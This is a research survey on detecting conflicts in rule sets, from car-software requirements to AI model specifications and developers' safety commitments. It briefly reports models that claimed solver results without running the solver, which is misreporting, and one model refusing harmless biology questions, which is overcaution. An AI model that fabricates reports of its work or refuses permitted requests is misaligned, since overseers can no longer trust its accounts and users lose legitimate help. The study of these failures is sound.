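Some codes rank their rules, as OpenAI's Model Spec does with levels of authority. Lawyers and designers of multi-agent systems also use general principles to decide which rule takes priority. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) lists three common principles, which favour the more specific rule, the more recent rule, or the rule from the higher authority. For example, "don't eat with your fingers" gives way to the more specific "if you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers".

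A ranking adds an exception to the lower-ranked rule. If the promise to withdraw dangerous models outranks the promise to hospitals, the hospital promise becomes "keep the model running for 90 days unless we have to withdraw it". The developer can then comply in all four rows of the table, but the hospital may lose its model without notice.

Legal systems often leave rules that can conflict in place and settle the conflicts as they arise. Hansson's *The Varieties of Permission* (2013) describes a country where employers may hire and fire as they please, and parliament then gives employees a right not to face discrimination. Parliament need not amend the older rule, and either rule might prevail in a particular case, depending on the circumstances. A reader of such a code can't tell from the text alone what someone will have to do in each situation.

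Some apparent conflicts need no ranking. Olson and colleagues consider someone who says that you must cook on Monday and then that helping someone else cook is optional. Both statements can hold, because you can do your duty by cooking in some other way, so the more specific statement doesn't override the general one.

A ranking without ties can resolve a conflict of any size if we apply it to the whole set. We go down the list and keep each commitment only if it can be met together with all those already kept. If the 40% promise to safety research ranks first, the one to customers second and the one to academics third, the developer keeps the first two and drops the third.

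Many methods instead use the ranking only when two rules conflict, so they never use it on the 40% promises, no two of which conflict. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, draws a graph in which each rule is a point and a line joins any two rules that conflict. One example joins a shop worker's duty to answer the phone immediately to his duty to serve customers at the till, because the phone may ring while he is serving someone. The method then colours the points so that any two joined by a line have different colours, and uses the colours to find groups of rules to adopt together. The graph for the three 40% promises has no lines, so all three can have the same colour and the method would treat them as compatible.

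Ties also leave conflicts unresolved. If the promise to safety research ranks first and the other two rank equally, the developer has room for only one of those two, and the ranking doesn't determine which. The general principles may not help either if all three promises come from the same policy, because they then have the same date and authority, and none is more specific than the others. Even when the principles apply, they can conflict, as when a team issues a new rule that contradicts an older one from the board. The developer then needs a further rule about which principle comes first.

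## How often do real rule sets contain conflicts that pairs miss?

Real rule sets often contain conflicts, even after careful review, but it is hard to say how many a pairwise check would miss. Most of the conflicts that researchers describe involve two or three rules, which may partly be because many tools test only pairs. The best evidence comes from car software, where researchers have tested some rule sets both in small groups of rules and as a whole.

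### Requirements for car software

Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *rt-Inconsistency*, tested six sets of 9 to 17 requirements for car components at Bosch, which had already reviewed them all thoroughly. Every set was consistent in the plain sense that some course of events satisfies all its requirements. But three sets were not rt-consistent, meaning a component could satisfy every requirement up to some moment and then be unable to avoid breaking one. Two sets passed this stricter test, and the checking program ran out of memory on the sixth.

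Post and colleagues' main example has two requirements. After a diagnostic request arrives, the infrared lamps must be on within 10 seconds, and they must also stay off for 6 seconds. If the request lasts from second 4 to second 10, the lamps have to be on by second 14 but off until second 16. Post and colleagues say that most of the flaws they found resembled this one, which suggests that most involved two requirements, but they give no count.

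In *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (2012), Post and Hoenicke extended the work to 16 sets of 9 to 81 requirements each. Their program could test 14 of them for consistency. None of the 14 was plainly inconsistent, but seven were not rt-consistent. Repairs took up to ten rounds because the check kept finding another conflict after the researchers thought they had fixed the problem. In one set of ten requirements, the repair deleted two, changed five and added seven.

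Both studies tested each set as a whole, so they could have detected conflicts of any size. Neither reports how many requirements each conflict needed.

Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, analyzed ten larger Bosch sets with 1,833 requirements in total. Their program tested two timed requirements at a time, together with all the invariants, which are rules without time limits that must hold at every moment. It found 300 conflicts.

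| Study | Sets | Requirements per set | What the program tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post and colleagues | 6 | 9–17 | whole sets | conflicts in 3 of the 5 sets it could check |
| Post and Hoenicke | 16 | 9–81 | whole sets | conflicts in 7 of the 14 sets it could check |
| Langenfeld and colleagues | 10 | 26–701 | two timed requirements plus all invariants | 300 conflicts, in 8 sets |

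The results of the first two studies overlap, so we can't add them. The 300 conflicts are also a poor guide to the number of mistakes, because a single badly worded requirement may clash with many others. One set of 100 requirements had 109 conflicts, while the largest set, with 701, had none. Even so, the findings mattered to Bosch. Of the program's roughly 310 results, which included nine requirements whose triggers could never occur, 100 counted as major issues.

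A strict pairwise check might miss some of the 300 conflicts, because they may depend on invariants. In a constructed example, an alarm must sound within 5 seconds of a fault, the loudspeaker must stay off for 10 seconds after a call begins, and the alarm can sound only when the loudspeaker is on. Any two of these rules are compatible, but all three conflict if a call begins just as a fault occurs. The program would find this conflict, because only two of the rules are timed. But Langenfeld and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 conflicts depended on an invariant.

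The program could not find conflicts that need three timed requirements. Langenfeld and colleagues say timing conflicts can often be reduced to "two or three" timed requirements plus invariants, and they expect small groups to reveal most such conflicts. But testing triples would have been slow. The largest set has 545 timed requirements, which make 148,240 pairs and 26,831,440 triples. Analysing this set with pairs took over four hours, so at the same rate triples would take about a month.

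### Small groups against whole sets

The same paper contains a more direct test of what small groups miss. Langenfeld and colleagues ran their program on 30 smaller sets, some from the earlier Bosch studies and others made up for testing. They also ran an older program that tests each set as a whole and answers only yes or no. Comparing the two sets of results gives:

| Whole set | Two timed requirements plus invariants | Number of sets |
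|---|---|---|
| conflict | conflict | 6 |
| no conflict | no conflict | 19 |
| conflict | no conflict | 1 |
| no answer | conflict or no conflict | 4 |

A conflict that small groups miss would appear in the third row. The one set there has only two requirements, and the disagreement came from an error in the older program. So in this sample, testing two timed requirements at a time revealed a problem in every set that had a conflict.

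This is encouraging but weak evidence. The six sets with conflicts may also have had larger conflicts, which a yes-or-no answer can't reveal. Six of the 19 sets without conflicts had fewer than three timed requirements, so they could not have contained a conflict among three. That leaves 13 informative sets, none with more than 14 timed requirements. Even if one set in ten had a conflict that pairwise checks miss, a random sample of 13 would contain no such set about one time in four, and these sets were not a random sample.

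### Nine traffic rules in every combination

Becker (2024), in *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*, tested groups of rules of every size. He took nine of the highway traffic rules that another researcher had written in logic and translated them into charts that show what a car must do in a given traffic situation. For each group, the method checks whether all the rules can apply at once and, if so, whether a car can obey them all.

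The test assumes that one rule in the group has the situation that begins last and ends first, and tries each rule in that role. Nine choices for this rule and 2⁸ possible groups of the others make 2,304 cases. The solver had to examine only 467 of them, because the program could skip any group containing a smaller group that already conflicted or whose rules could never apply together. No group of more than three rules needed testing, and the whole analysis took about 80 seconds.

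Three rules conflicted pairwise, and Becker reports no larger conflict. One of them, as formalised, required cars to stay in the right lane, so it conflicted with the other two, which were about changing lanes. Those two conflicted with each other because of how Becker formalised one of them, a ban on overtaking on the right except from an acceleration lane. He made the forbidden manoeuvre the rule's trigger and the exception its requirement.

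Nine rules are too few to estimate how common conflicts among three or more rules are. The program's approximations prevent false alarms but may cause it to miss real conflicts. Still, the experiment shows that testing larger groups can be practical when most rules can't apply at the same time.

### Privacy norms from a survey

*Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016) reports much larger numbers, but they measure something different. The researchers asked 451 current or recent students in the United States about 1,411 ways of sharing information at a university. A typical question was whether a professor may share a student's grades with a teaching assistant in confidence. About 30 people answered each question, and a norm counted as approved if more than half said yes.

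This gave 315 approved norms and 1,096 rejected ones. A majority said no to only 645 of the rejected norms. The others were rejected because the answers were split or because some people thought the question made no sense.

The researchers then used the solver Z3 to check, for each rejected norm, whether any approved norm allowed a flow of information that the rejected norm described. It found no such flows when they assumed that nobody holds two roles. When they allowed for realistic overlaps between roles, it found that the approved norms failed to enforce 138 of the 1,096 rejections, or about 13%.

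For example, people approved of a professor sharing a test result with a teaching assistant, but not with other students. A teaching assistant can also be a student, so the first norm permits sharing that the second was meant to prevent. The professor can still respect both norms by not sharing the result with that assistant. The 138 cases are therefore gaps in enforcement, not duties that nobody can keep together.

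A pairwise check would also have found all 138, provided it used the same facts about who can hold which roles. The system allows a flow if at least one approved norm allows it, so whenever it allows a flow it should block, we can point to a single approved norm and a single rejected one.

Another test in the same study covered longer chains. If A may send some information to B, and B may send it on to C, the test requires that A may also send it directly to C. With a stricter approval threshold of 66%, only 115 norms counted as approved, and the solver found 59 violations of this requirement. In one example, which no two of the norms involved would reveal, a teaching assistant may tell a professor about a struggling student's attendance, and the professor may tell the head of department, but the assistant may not tell the head directly.

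The 59 violations show that people can approve rules one at a time without noticing what the rules allow in combination. But the violations are not conflicts between duties, because nobody has to pass the information on. There may be a good reason for the difference, if people want the professor to decide what the head of department needs to know.

### How many conditions it takes to trigger a fault

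Software testing offers an indirect measure. In 2004, Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo studied how many conditions had to occur together to trigger known software faults. A fault may appear whenever one setting has a certain value, or only when several settings have certain values at once.

| Software | One condition | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Most conditions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
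| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 4 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |

If conflicts between rules followed the same pattern, checking pairs would miss 3% to 30% of them, but there are good reasons not to apply these percentages to rules.

The number of conditions that trigger a fault can differ from the number of rules in a conflict. The three promises of 40% each of a developer's computing power conflict without any special condition, while the mine pump's two rules conflict only when there is both methane and high water. A fault is also a mistake in the program, whereas rules can conflict even if each is sensible by itself. Lists of known faults also leave out unnoticed ones, many of which probably need a rare combination of conditions.

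### Why pairwise tools bias the record

A tool that tests only pairs of rules can find only conflicts between two rules. Its results can show that these conflicts are common, but not that conflicts among three or more rules are rare.

In *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, Santos, Zahn and colleagues surveyed methods for finding conflicts among the rules that govern software agents. All the detection methods they found, described in 28 papers, compare norms two at a time. Santos and colleagues point out that some conflicts appear only when more than two norms are analysed together. MuNoCC, the checker from the red shirt example, tests larger groups, but the trials described earlier measured its speed, not how often real norms conflict.

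The survey's definition of a conflict encourages this focus on pairs. Like Robaldo and Pozzato's definition, it covers only cases in which fulfilling one norm violates another, so it excludes the three 40% promises.

The real-time tests by Langenfeld and colleagues and by Jéron and colleagues have a weaker form of the same bias. Both teams worked mainly with pairs, because testing larger groups takes much longer.

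Checking firewall rules in pairs can miss a useless rule. A typical firewall applies the first rule that matches a message. In a constructed example, one rule blocks the lower half of a range of addresses, the next blocks the upper half, and a third lets the whole range through. The third rule never has any effect, but comparing it with either of the others shows only a partial overlap. FIREMAN, a checker that Lihua Yuan and colleagues presented in 2006, finds such rules by comparing each one with the combined effect of all the earlier ones. A useless rule doesn't make the rule set impossible to follow, because the order of the rules settles every disagreement.

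Human review may bias the record in the other direction. Post and Hoenicke guess that reviewers at Bosch had removed any obvious inconsistencies before the program ran. If reviewers find contradictions between two rules more easily than those among three, the conflicts that survive review should tend to involve more rules than the ones people originally wrote. Nobody in these studies compared the rules before and after review, so the size of this effect is unknown.

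None of the studies of real rules reports the share of minimal conflicts with three or more members, which would answer the question directly. For rules that a solver can test as a whole, researchers could measure something close to it by repairing every conflict between two rules and then testing the whole set again. Any conflict that remained would be one that a pairwise check had missed, and researchers could use deletion or QuickXplain to find how many rules are needed to produce it.

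## Can language models find inconsistencies in rules written in prose?

A solver needs rules in logic, but AI developers write theirs in prose. One option is to translate the prose into logic, usually with a language model, and give the result to a solver. The other is to ask a language model directly whether the rules conflict. Both methods risk misreading the rules, and in the second the model may also reason badly about rules it has read correctly. Models asked directly have still found real conflicts, including several in OpenAI's published rules for its models. But most of the conflicts in tests of this second method involve only two statements, so we know much less about how well models detect conflicts among three or more.

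### Translating prose into logic

Xie and colleagues argue against translating model specifications into formal languages. Specifications rely on differences between "may", "should" and "must", and on defaults and exceptions, which formal languages tend to flatten. For example, an assistant might be told that it should answer briefly and must include safety warnings. If a translator makes both rules strict, a solver may report a conflict where a reader would see that the warnings take priority. If the translator treats the brevity rule as advice and leaves it out, the solver can't find any conflict that involves it.

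Logic can preserve more of these differences than the argument suggests. *PolicyKG* (2026) translates institutional policies using separate operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, so "may" and "must" stay distinct. It has no separate operator for "should", but a MaxSAT solver could treat "should" as a weighted commitment and drop it only when it can't satisfy every commitment. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that can represent defaults.

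It is harder to tell whether a translation means the same as the original. *Law And Order* (2026) notes, for tax law, that a translation can run without errors and still encode a different rule.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, looked for doubtful translations of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Their program, VeriMed, gave a language model a fixed list of 85 variables to keep terms consistent across the translated rules. The model translated each requirement five times for a solver, which searched for situations that one version allowed and another ruled out. Twelve requirements had conflicting versions. For example, one requirement covered flow rates of "0 to 200" and another "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, and the translations disagreed at exactly 200. The model then reworded the twelve requirements until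 all five translations of each agreed.

Five matching translations may still share the same mistake. A round-trip check has a similar weakness. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a rule into logic, back into prose, and into logic again, then accepts the translation if the two logical versions are equivalent. If the first step changed "may" to "must", the new prose would probably also say "must", and the two logical versions would match.

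Using several models can expose some of these mistakes. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models translate ten provisions of EU law and used a SAT solver to list the cases on which the translations disagreed. Even translations with very similar structures gave different answers in many cases.

Translators also have to decide which unstated assumptions to include. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, asked five models to translate clauses from non-disclosure agreements into logic, along with any assumptions they needed. The models invented some assumptions, such as duties that outlast the agreement. In a consistency check, an extra assumption can only narrow the range of possible actions, so an invented assumption can create a false conflict and a missing one can hide a real conflict.

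Wang and colleagues also told the models to run a solver on their translations and report the result. The models often ran nothing and reported a result that differed from the real solver's. This happened in 15% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for Qwen2.5-72B (29% excluding translations that didn't work). Anyone using this approach should therefore run the solver separately.

### A clean result from the solver

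The solver found the 64 dialysis requirements consistent, but this is weak evidence. VeriMed uses the plain test for conditional duties, which requires only that some state of the machine satisfy every requirement. Thirty-nine of the 64 are if-then rules, which the machine satisfies whenever their triggers are absent.

Hall and Eiers also replaced one requirement at a time with a faulty version, and all 64 altered sets passed the consistency test. One set required the machine to do the opposite of disconnecting the patient and sounding an alarm when the dialysis fluid was too cold. A faulty rule doesn't have to contradict the others, so a consistency test can miss it even if the translation is perfect. VeriMed detected 63 of the 64 faults by comparing each altered rule with the original, but someone checking a newly written policy has no correct original to compare it with.

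VeriMed also describes the machine at a single moment, so it can only approximate a rule such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped". *LTLGuard* (2026) translates requirements into temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events. If the requirements conflict, it returns a conflicting subset.

A reported conflict might come from the prose or from the translation. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) translates financial laws, treats a conflict among them as a sign of a bad translation, and revises the translation until the conflict disappears. That could erase a real contradiction in the law. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) takes a safer approach. It links each translated rule to its original sentence, and a person reviews any rule that the program flags as a possible misreading.

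AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, already uses this kind of translation in a tool that checks text against a policy translated into logic. The tool's quality report lists conflicting rules, and while any conflict remains, every check returns "impossible". AWS's *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* suggests asking an AI assistant to explain the conflict and propose a change, such as deleting one rule or merging the two. A conflict among three rules might need a different repair.

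### Auditing OpenAI's Model Spec

Xie and colleagues' program, VeriSpec, leaves the rules in prose. They tested it on the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. VeriSpec works as follows:

1. Split the document into rules, and record when each rule applies, what it then requires and how much authority it has. This gave 405 rules. Nearly half of them (190) have the highest authority, root. Most of the others are guidelines (108) or user-level rules (87), and only 20 belong to the system and developer levels.
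2. Attach the definitions, examples and exceptions that a reader needs to interpret each rule.
3. Group rules that have the same authority and govern related behaviour. This gave 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules, and some rules belong to more than one group. VeriSpec doesn't compare rules from different levels, because the higher-ranked rule prevails.
4. Ask a language model, Claude Opus 5, to look for conflicts in each group, and repeat this five times.

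A report must include two rules, a concrete situation in which both apply, an argument that no response could satisfy both, and an explanation of why the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict.

The 160 requests produced 13 different reports. Two reviewers examined each independently, then discussed their disagreements. They accepted five, a precision of 38.5%. The run cost $55.62, or $11.12 per accepted conflict. The Model Spec's developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions.

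In one accepted conflict, a user sends code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. Under one rule, the model should not change anything the user didn't ask it to change. Under another, code meant for use "should typically be executable with no syntax errors". The model breaks the first rule if it fixes the error and the second if it doesn't. The word "typically" might allow an exception, but the reviewers still counted this as a conflict.

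Another accepted conflict depends on a background fact. The model should obey applicable law, and it must tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons. Xie and colleagues describe a hypothetical local law that requires the model to omit some information and also forbids it to mention the omission. The model cannot follow both rules where such a law applies, but it can elsewhere.

A third accepted case doesn't seem to meet the paper's own definition. A user describes putting her child at risk and asks the model to say she isn't a bad mother. Under one rule, the model "may" follow norms of politeness, and another rule forbids flattery. A model that declines to reassure her breaks neither rule. The case is a conflict only in Hill's sense, because the model can't use the permission without breaking the rule against flattery.

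Keeping the word "may" in a rule doesn't guarantee that a judge will treat it as a permission. Language models can also read too much into words like "must" and "should". *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that adding such words to commonsense sentences made most models more likely to say the sentences expressed a duty.

### What made the audit work

Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods. All of them used Claude Opus 5 and made five attempts.

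| Method | Reports | Accepted | Precision | Total cost | Cost per accepted conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with the whole document | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 | – |
| Single prompt with the whole document | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 | – |
| Text of one section at a time, evidence required | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 | $58.64 |
| Rules grouped by section, evidence required | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 | $63.94 |
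| VeriSpec's groups, no evidence required | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 | $15.82 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 | $11.12 |

The two methods that used the whole document often flagged a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. The two methods that worked section by section found only the conflict about legal omissions, whose rules appear in the same section. Requiring evidence improved precision the most. Without that requirement, the model produced 221 reports, and the reviewers rejected all but three.

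These results come from one document, and nobody knows how many conflicts it contains, so we can't calculate what share of them VeriSpec finds. Xie and colleagues say that the number of different reports levelled off by the fifth attempt, but they didn't make a sixth to confirm this.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) reports less encouraging results from testing older programs and language models on ten privacy policies. One older program, PolicyLint, reported five contradictions, all in the retailer Shein's policy and none of them real. No real contradiction was found by every language model with every prompt, so relying on a single model or prompt is risky.

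### Conflicts among three rules

VeriSpec's definition of inconsistency covers only two rules at a time. Suppose an assistant must keep its answers under 50 words, repeat the user's question in full, and list every side effect of a medicine the user asks about. If the question and the list each take 30 words, the assistant can follow any two of these rules but not all three. Each VeriSpec report names exactly two rules, so it cannot describe this conflict even if the model detects it.

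The definition extends easily to groups of three or more rules. A group is inconsistent if there is a feasible situation in which all its rules apply and no response satisfies them all. Each request already gives the model up to 26 rules, so checking larger groups wouldn't take more requests, but the model would have more to consider, since 26 rules contain 325 pairs and 2,600 triples. Xie and colleagues' results don't show how well a model would find these larger conflicts.

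VeriSpec can also miss conflicts because it compares only rules of equal authority. Suppose the word limit is a root-level rule and the other two are user-level rules. The word limit outranks the other two, but the ranking doesn't determine which of those two to break. VeriSpec never puts these three rules in the same group, so it would miss the conflict even with the broader definition.

### Asking a model about whole sets

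QXR, a program by He and colleagues, looks for conflicts of any size. It gives a language model a set of claims and asks whether the set is consistent. If the model answers no, the QuickXplain algorithm tests smaller sets until it finds a minimal conflict. QXR then removes one of the conflicting claims from the full set and checks the remaining claims again.

If QXR has several conflicts to repair at once, it uses a greedy method, which repeatedly removes the claim that appears in the most unresolved conflicts. For m conflicts, this removes at most 1 + ln m times as many claims as necessary. In the experiments, however, QXR found and repaired one conflict at a time, which can remove more claims than necessary. In the earlier example about deadlines for a risk report, C1 conflicted with C6, and C1, C2 and C3 together also conflicted. Dropping C1 resolves both conflicts. If QXR found the first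 conflict and dropped C6, it would have to drop another claim to resolve the second.

He and colleagues compared QXR with asking the same model, in a single prompt, for the largest consistent set of claims. The tests used two collections of factual claims, VitaminC and FEVER, arranged in sets of about 30. Recall is the share of valid claims that a method keeps:

| Model | VitaminC, single prompt | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, single prompt | FEVER, QXR |
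|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.617 | 0.957 | 0.901 | 0.947 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.574 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.958 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.730 | 0.990 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.975 | 0.980 |

With a single prompt, models usually removed the contradictions but also threw out many valid claims. QXR improved recall on VitaminC for all seven models in the study. The gains on FEVER were generally smaller, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with QXR. In a third test, on retrieved passages that gave conflicting answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept more valid passages with QXR but also more contradictory ones, so its overall score fell slightly.

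The VitaminC scores don't measure skill at finding conflicts among three or more claims. He and colleagues planted two to six contradictions in each set, each between a claim and an altered version of it. An accurate pairwise check would find them all, though checking 30 claims would take 435 questions. In FEVER, a conflict consists of a false claim and a set of evidence against it, so some may have more than two members. The published statistics give the number of conflicts but not their sizes.

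QXR also depends on a long series of correct answers. Finding a conflicting pair among 30 claims can take about 20 questions. If each answer had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 20 would be right only about 36% of the time. Some errors might do no harm, but others would make QuickXplain identify the wrong claims. He and colleagues prove that the remaining claims are consistent if the judge is perfect. With a real model, we know only that the model classified them as consistent.

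### Training a model to score sets

Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, trained a small language model for this task instead of prompting a large one. Their model, SC-Energy, reads a set of statements and returns a number called an energy, which should be low for consistent sets and high for inconsistent ones. Given a consistent set C and an inconsistent set I, the training loss is

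max(0, E(C) − E(I) + α).

The loss is zero once the inconsistent set scores at least α higher than the consistent one. Training also includes combined sets, so that the model learns to give higher scores to sets with more contradictions. Sets that score above a threshold, chosen on separate data, count as inconsistent.

Song and colleagues made two datasets. Set-LConVQA contains questions and answers, such as a desk that is brown in one answer and pink in another, and every inconsistent set includes a conflicting pair. Set-SNLI also includes some sets that conflict only as a whole. For example, a train arrives at 8 or 9, it doesn't arrive at 8, and it doesn't arrive at 9. In the results below, a perfect score is 1:

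| Method | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pair by pair | 0.566 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4o, whole set | 0.926 | 0.710 |
| SC-Energy trained on both datasets, pair by pair | 0.440 | 0.534 |
| SC-Energy trained on both datasets, whole set | 0.969 | 0.941 |

Judging whole sets worked much better than checking pairs, even on Set-LConVQA, where every conflict is visible in a pair. The pairwise methods did badly there because they reported too many conflicts. A single false alarm makes a whole set count as inconsistent, and larger sets have more pairs that could produce one. A set of six statements has 15 pairs, so if each compatible pair had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, more than half of all consistent sets of six would fail. Pairwise checks of prose can therefore report false conflicts as well as miss conflicts that involve more than two statements.

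SC-Energy also identified exactly the right contradictory answers in 92% of Set-LConVQA cases, compared with 73% for GPT-4o. But when trained only on Set-LConVQA, it scored 0.432 on Set-SNLI, barely better than the 0.416 for calling every set inconsistent. Training on a further 200 examples from Set-SNLI raised the score to 0.727. Using SC-Energy on safety commitments would probably first require collecting labelled examples of consistent and inconsistent commitments.

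### Disagreement between models as a clue

Researchers can also look for flaws in a specification less directly, by watching how models behave. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values compete. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

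Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. For each request, the measure of disagreement was the larger of the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues then used three models as judges to check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. They reasoned that if the rules are clear, a varied set of answers should include at least one that complies, so if every answer fails, the rules may be at fault. The judges found, by majority vote, that all five answers were non-compliant or ambiguous for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. Among the requests with strong disagreement,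 this share rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

Because the judges compare each answer with the whole specification, this method could reveal a conflict among three rules. In some cases where all five models failed, Zhang and colleagues found a clash between the instruction to assume that users mean well and the safety restrictions. Five failed answers don't prove that every answer would fail, but if the judges are right, one compliant answer shows that the model can follow all the rules in that situation. Even at the highest levels of disagreement, at least one answer complied about 90% of the time.

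The judges often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). At the highest levels of disagreement, all five answers failed for 9.7% of requests by majority vote, but for 49.4% if any one judge's objection was enough. Some disputes came from unclear wording in the specification, which is a flaw but not a contradiction.

Models may also disagree for reasons unrelated to the specification. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 refused some harmless biology questions that Claude Sonnet 4 answered, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to Opus. Xie and colleagues point out that models may differ in training or ability, and that outsiders don't know which version of a specification a company used to train a given model. Models can also handle a contradiction in the same way, and then comparing their responses won't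 reveal it.

The way researchers ask about values can also distort the results. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare pairs of values and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models chose one of these answers in 48% to 100% of cases, so a forced choice can make a weak preference look like a firm one. This objection applies only partly to the study by Zhang and colleagues, because its models could write any answer and its scale had a neutral midpoint.

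### What each method can certify

Apart from the translation methods, none of these approaches proves anything about a set of rules by itself, but some of their results are much easier for a person to check than others.

| Method | What a reported conflict establishes | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and a solver | the translated rules conflict | the translated rules are consistent in the sense tested |
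| VeriSpec | there is a specific argument about two rules to check | the model reported no conflicting pair in any group |
| QXR | the model judged a small set inconsistent | the model judged the remaining set consistent |
| SC-Energy | the score was above the threshold | the score was below the threshold |
| Disagreement between models | the request deserves a closer look | little, unless an answer complies with every rule |

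VeriSpec's reports are useful because they give a reviewer a concrete situation to examine. The direct judging methods don't require a model to give anything similar when it finds no conflict. The model could describe a situation and propose a response that follows every rule. A reviewer could then check that response against the rules one at a time, without checking pairs or triples.

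## What have AI developers promised, and which promises can be checked?

As of late 2026, leading AI developers have made safety promises in several kinds of document, and new promises rarely cancel old ones. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a convenient example because it has published nine versions of its safety framework, more than any other company.

The earliest promises date from 2023, when the Biden administration collected voluntary pledges from seven companies in July and eight more in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,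 reports that four more companies signed later and that twelve companies have published such a protocol.

The current safety frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic has also published a companion document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI has published one called the Frontier Governance Framework.

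In September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not legally enforceable. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them.

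Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this and similar steps as ones Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Anyone listing the company's commitments from its framework alone would miss this one.

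### What the laws add

California's SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, but it doesn't prevent the developer from weakening the promises in it. The developer writes the framework and may revise it. After a material change, it has thirty days to publish the new text with a justification (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*).

A promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may have no legal force under SB 53, because Anthropic addresses that law through separate documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework that may serve some legal requirements but isn't meant to cover them all.

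New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic (2026) noted when announcing version 3 of its policy.

In the European Union, companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signatories must maintain a framework, reassess it at least once a year, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Each update needs a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

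The Code also requires each signatory's framework to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. If a model reaches the highest tier, the signatory must then define another. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but the wording that METR quotes from it doesn't require the thresholds to be measurable.

### Six forms of promise

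Most of the promises in these documents take one of six forms. The first example below is from OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, and the others are from Anthropic's policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) helps oversee it.

| Form | Example | What a solver needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold and safeguard | no deployment of a highly capable model "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized" | a list of safeguards that count as sufficient |
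| Deadline | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | the date of the last report |
| Disclosure | "we will publicly share the updated version prior to or on its effective date" | nothing more |
| Confidentiality | "External reviewers will be bound by obligations not to disclose confidential information" | a list of what is confidential |
| Procedure | policy changes are "proposed by the CEO and RSO, and approved by the Board" after consulting the LTBT | a test of what counts as consultation |
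| Aspiration | "We broadly expect to lead the industry" in reducing risks | a decision on whether this is a commitment |

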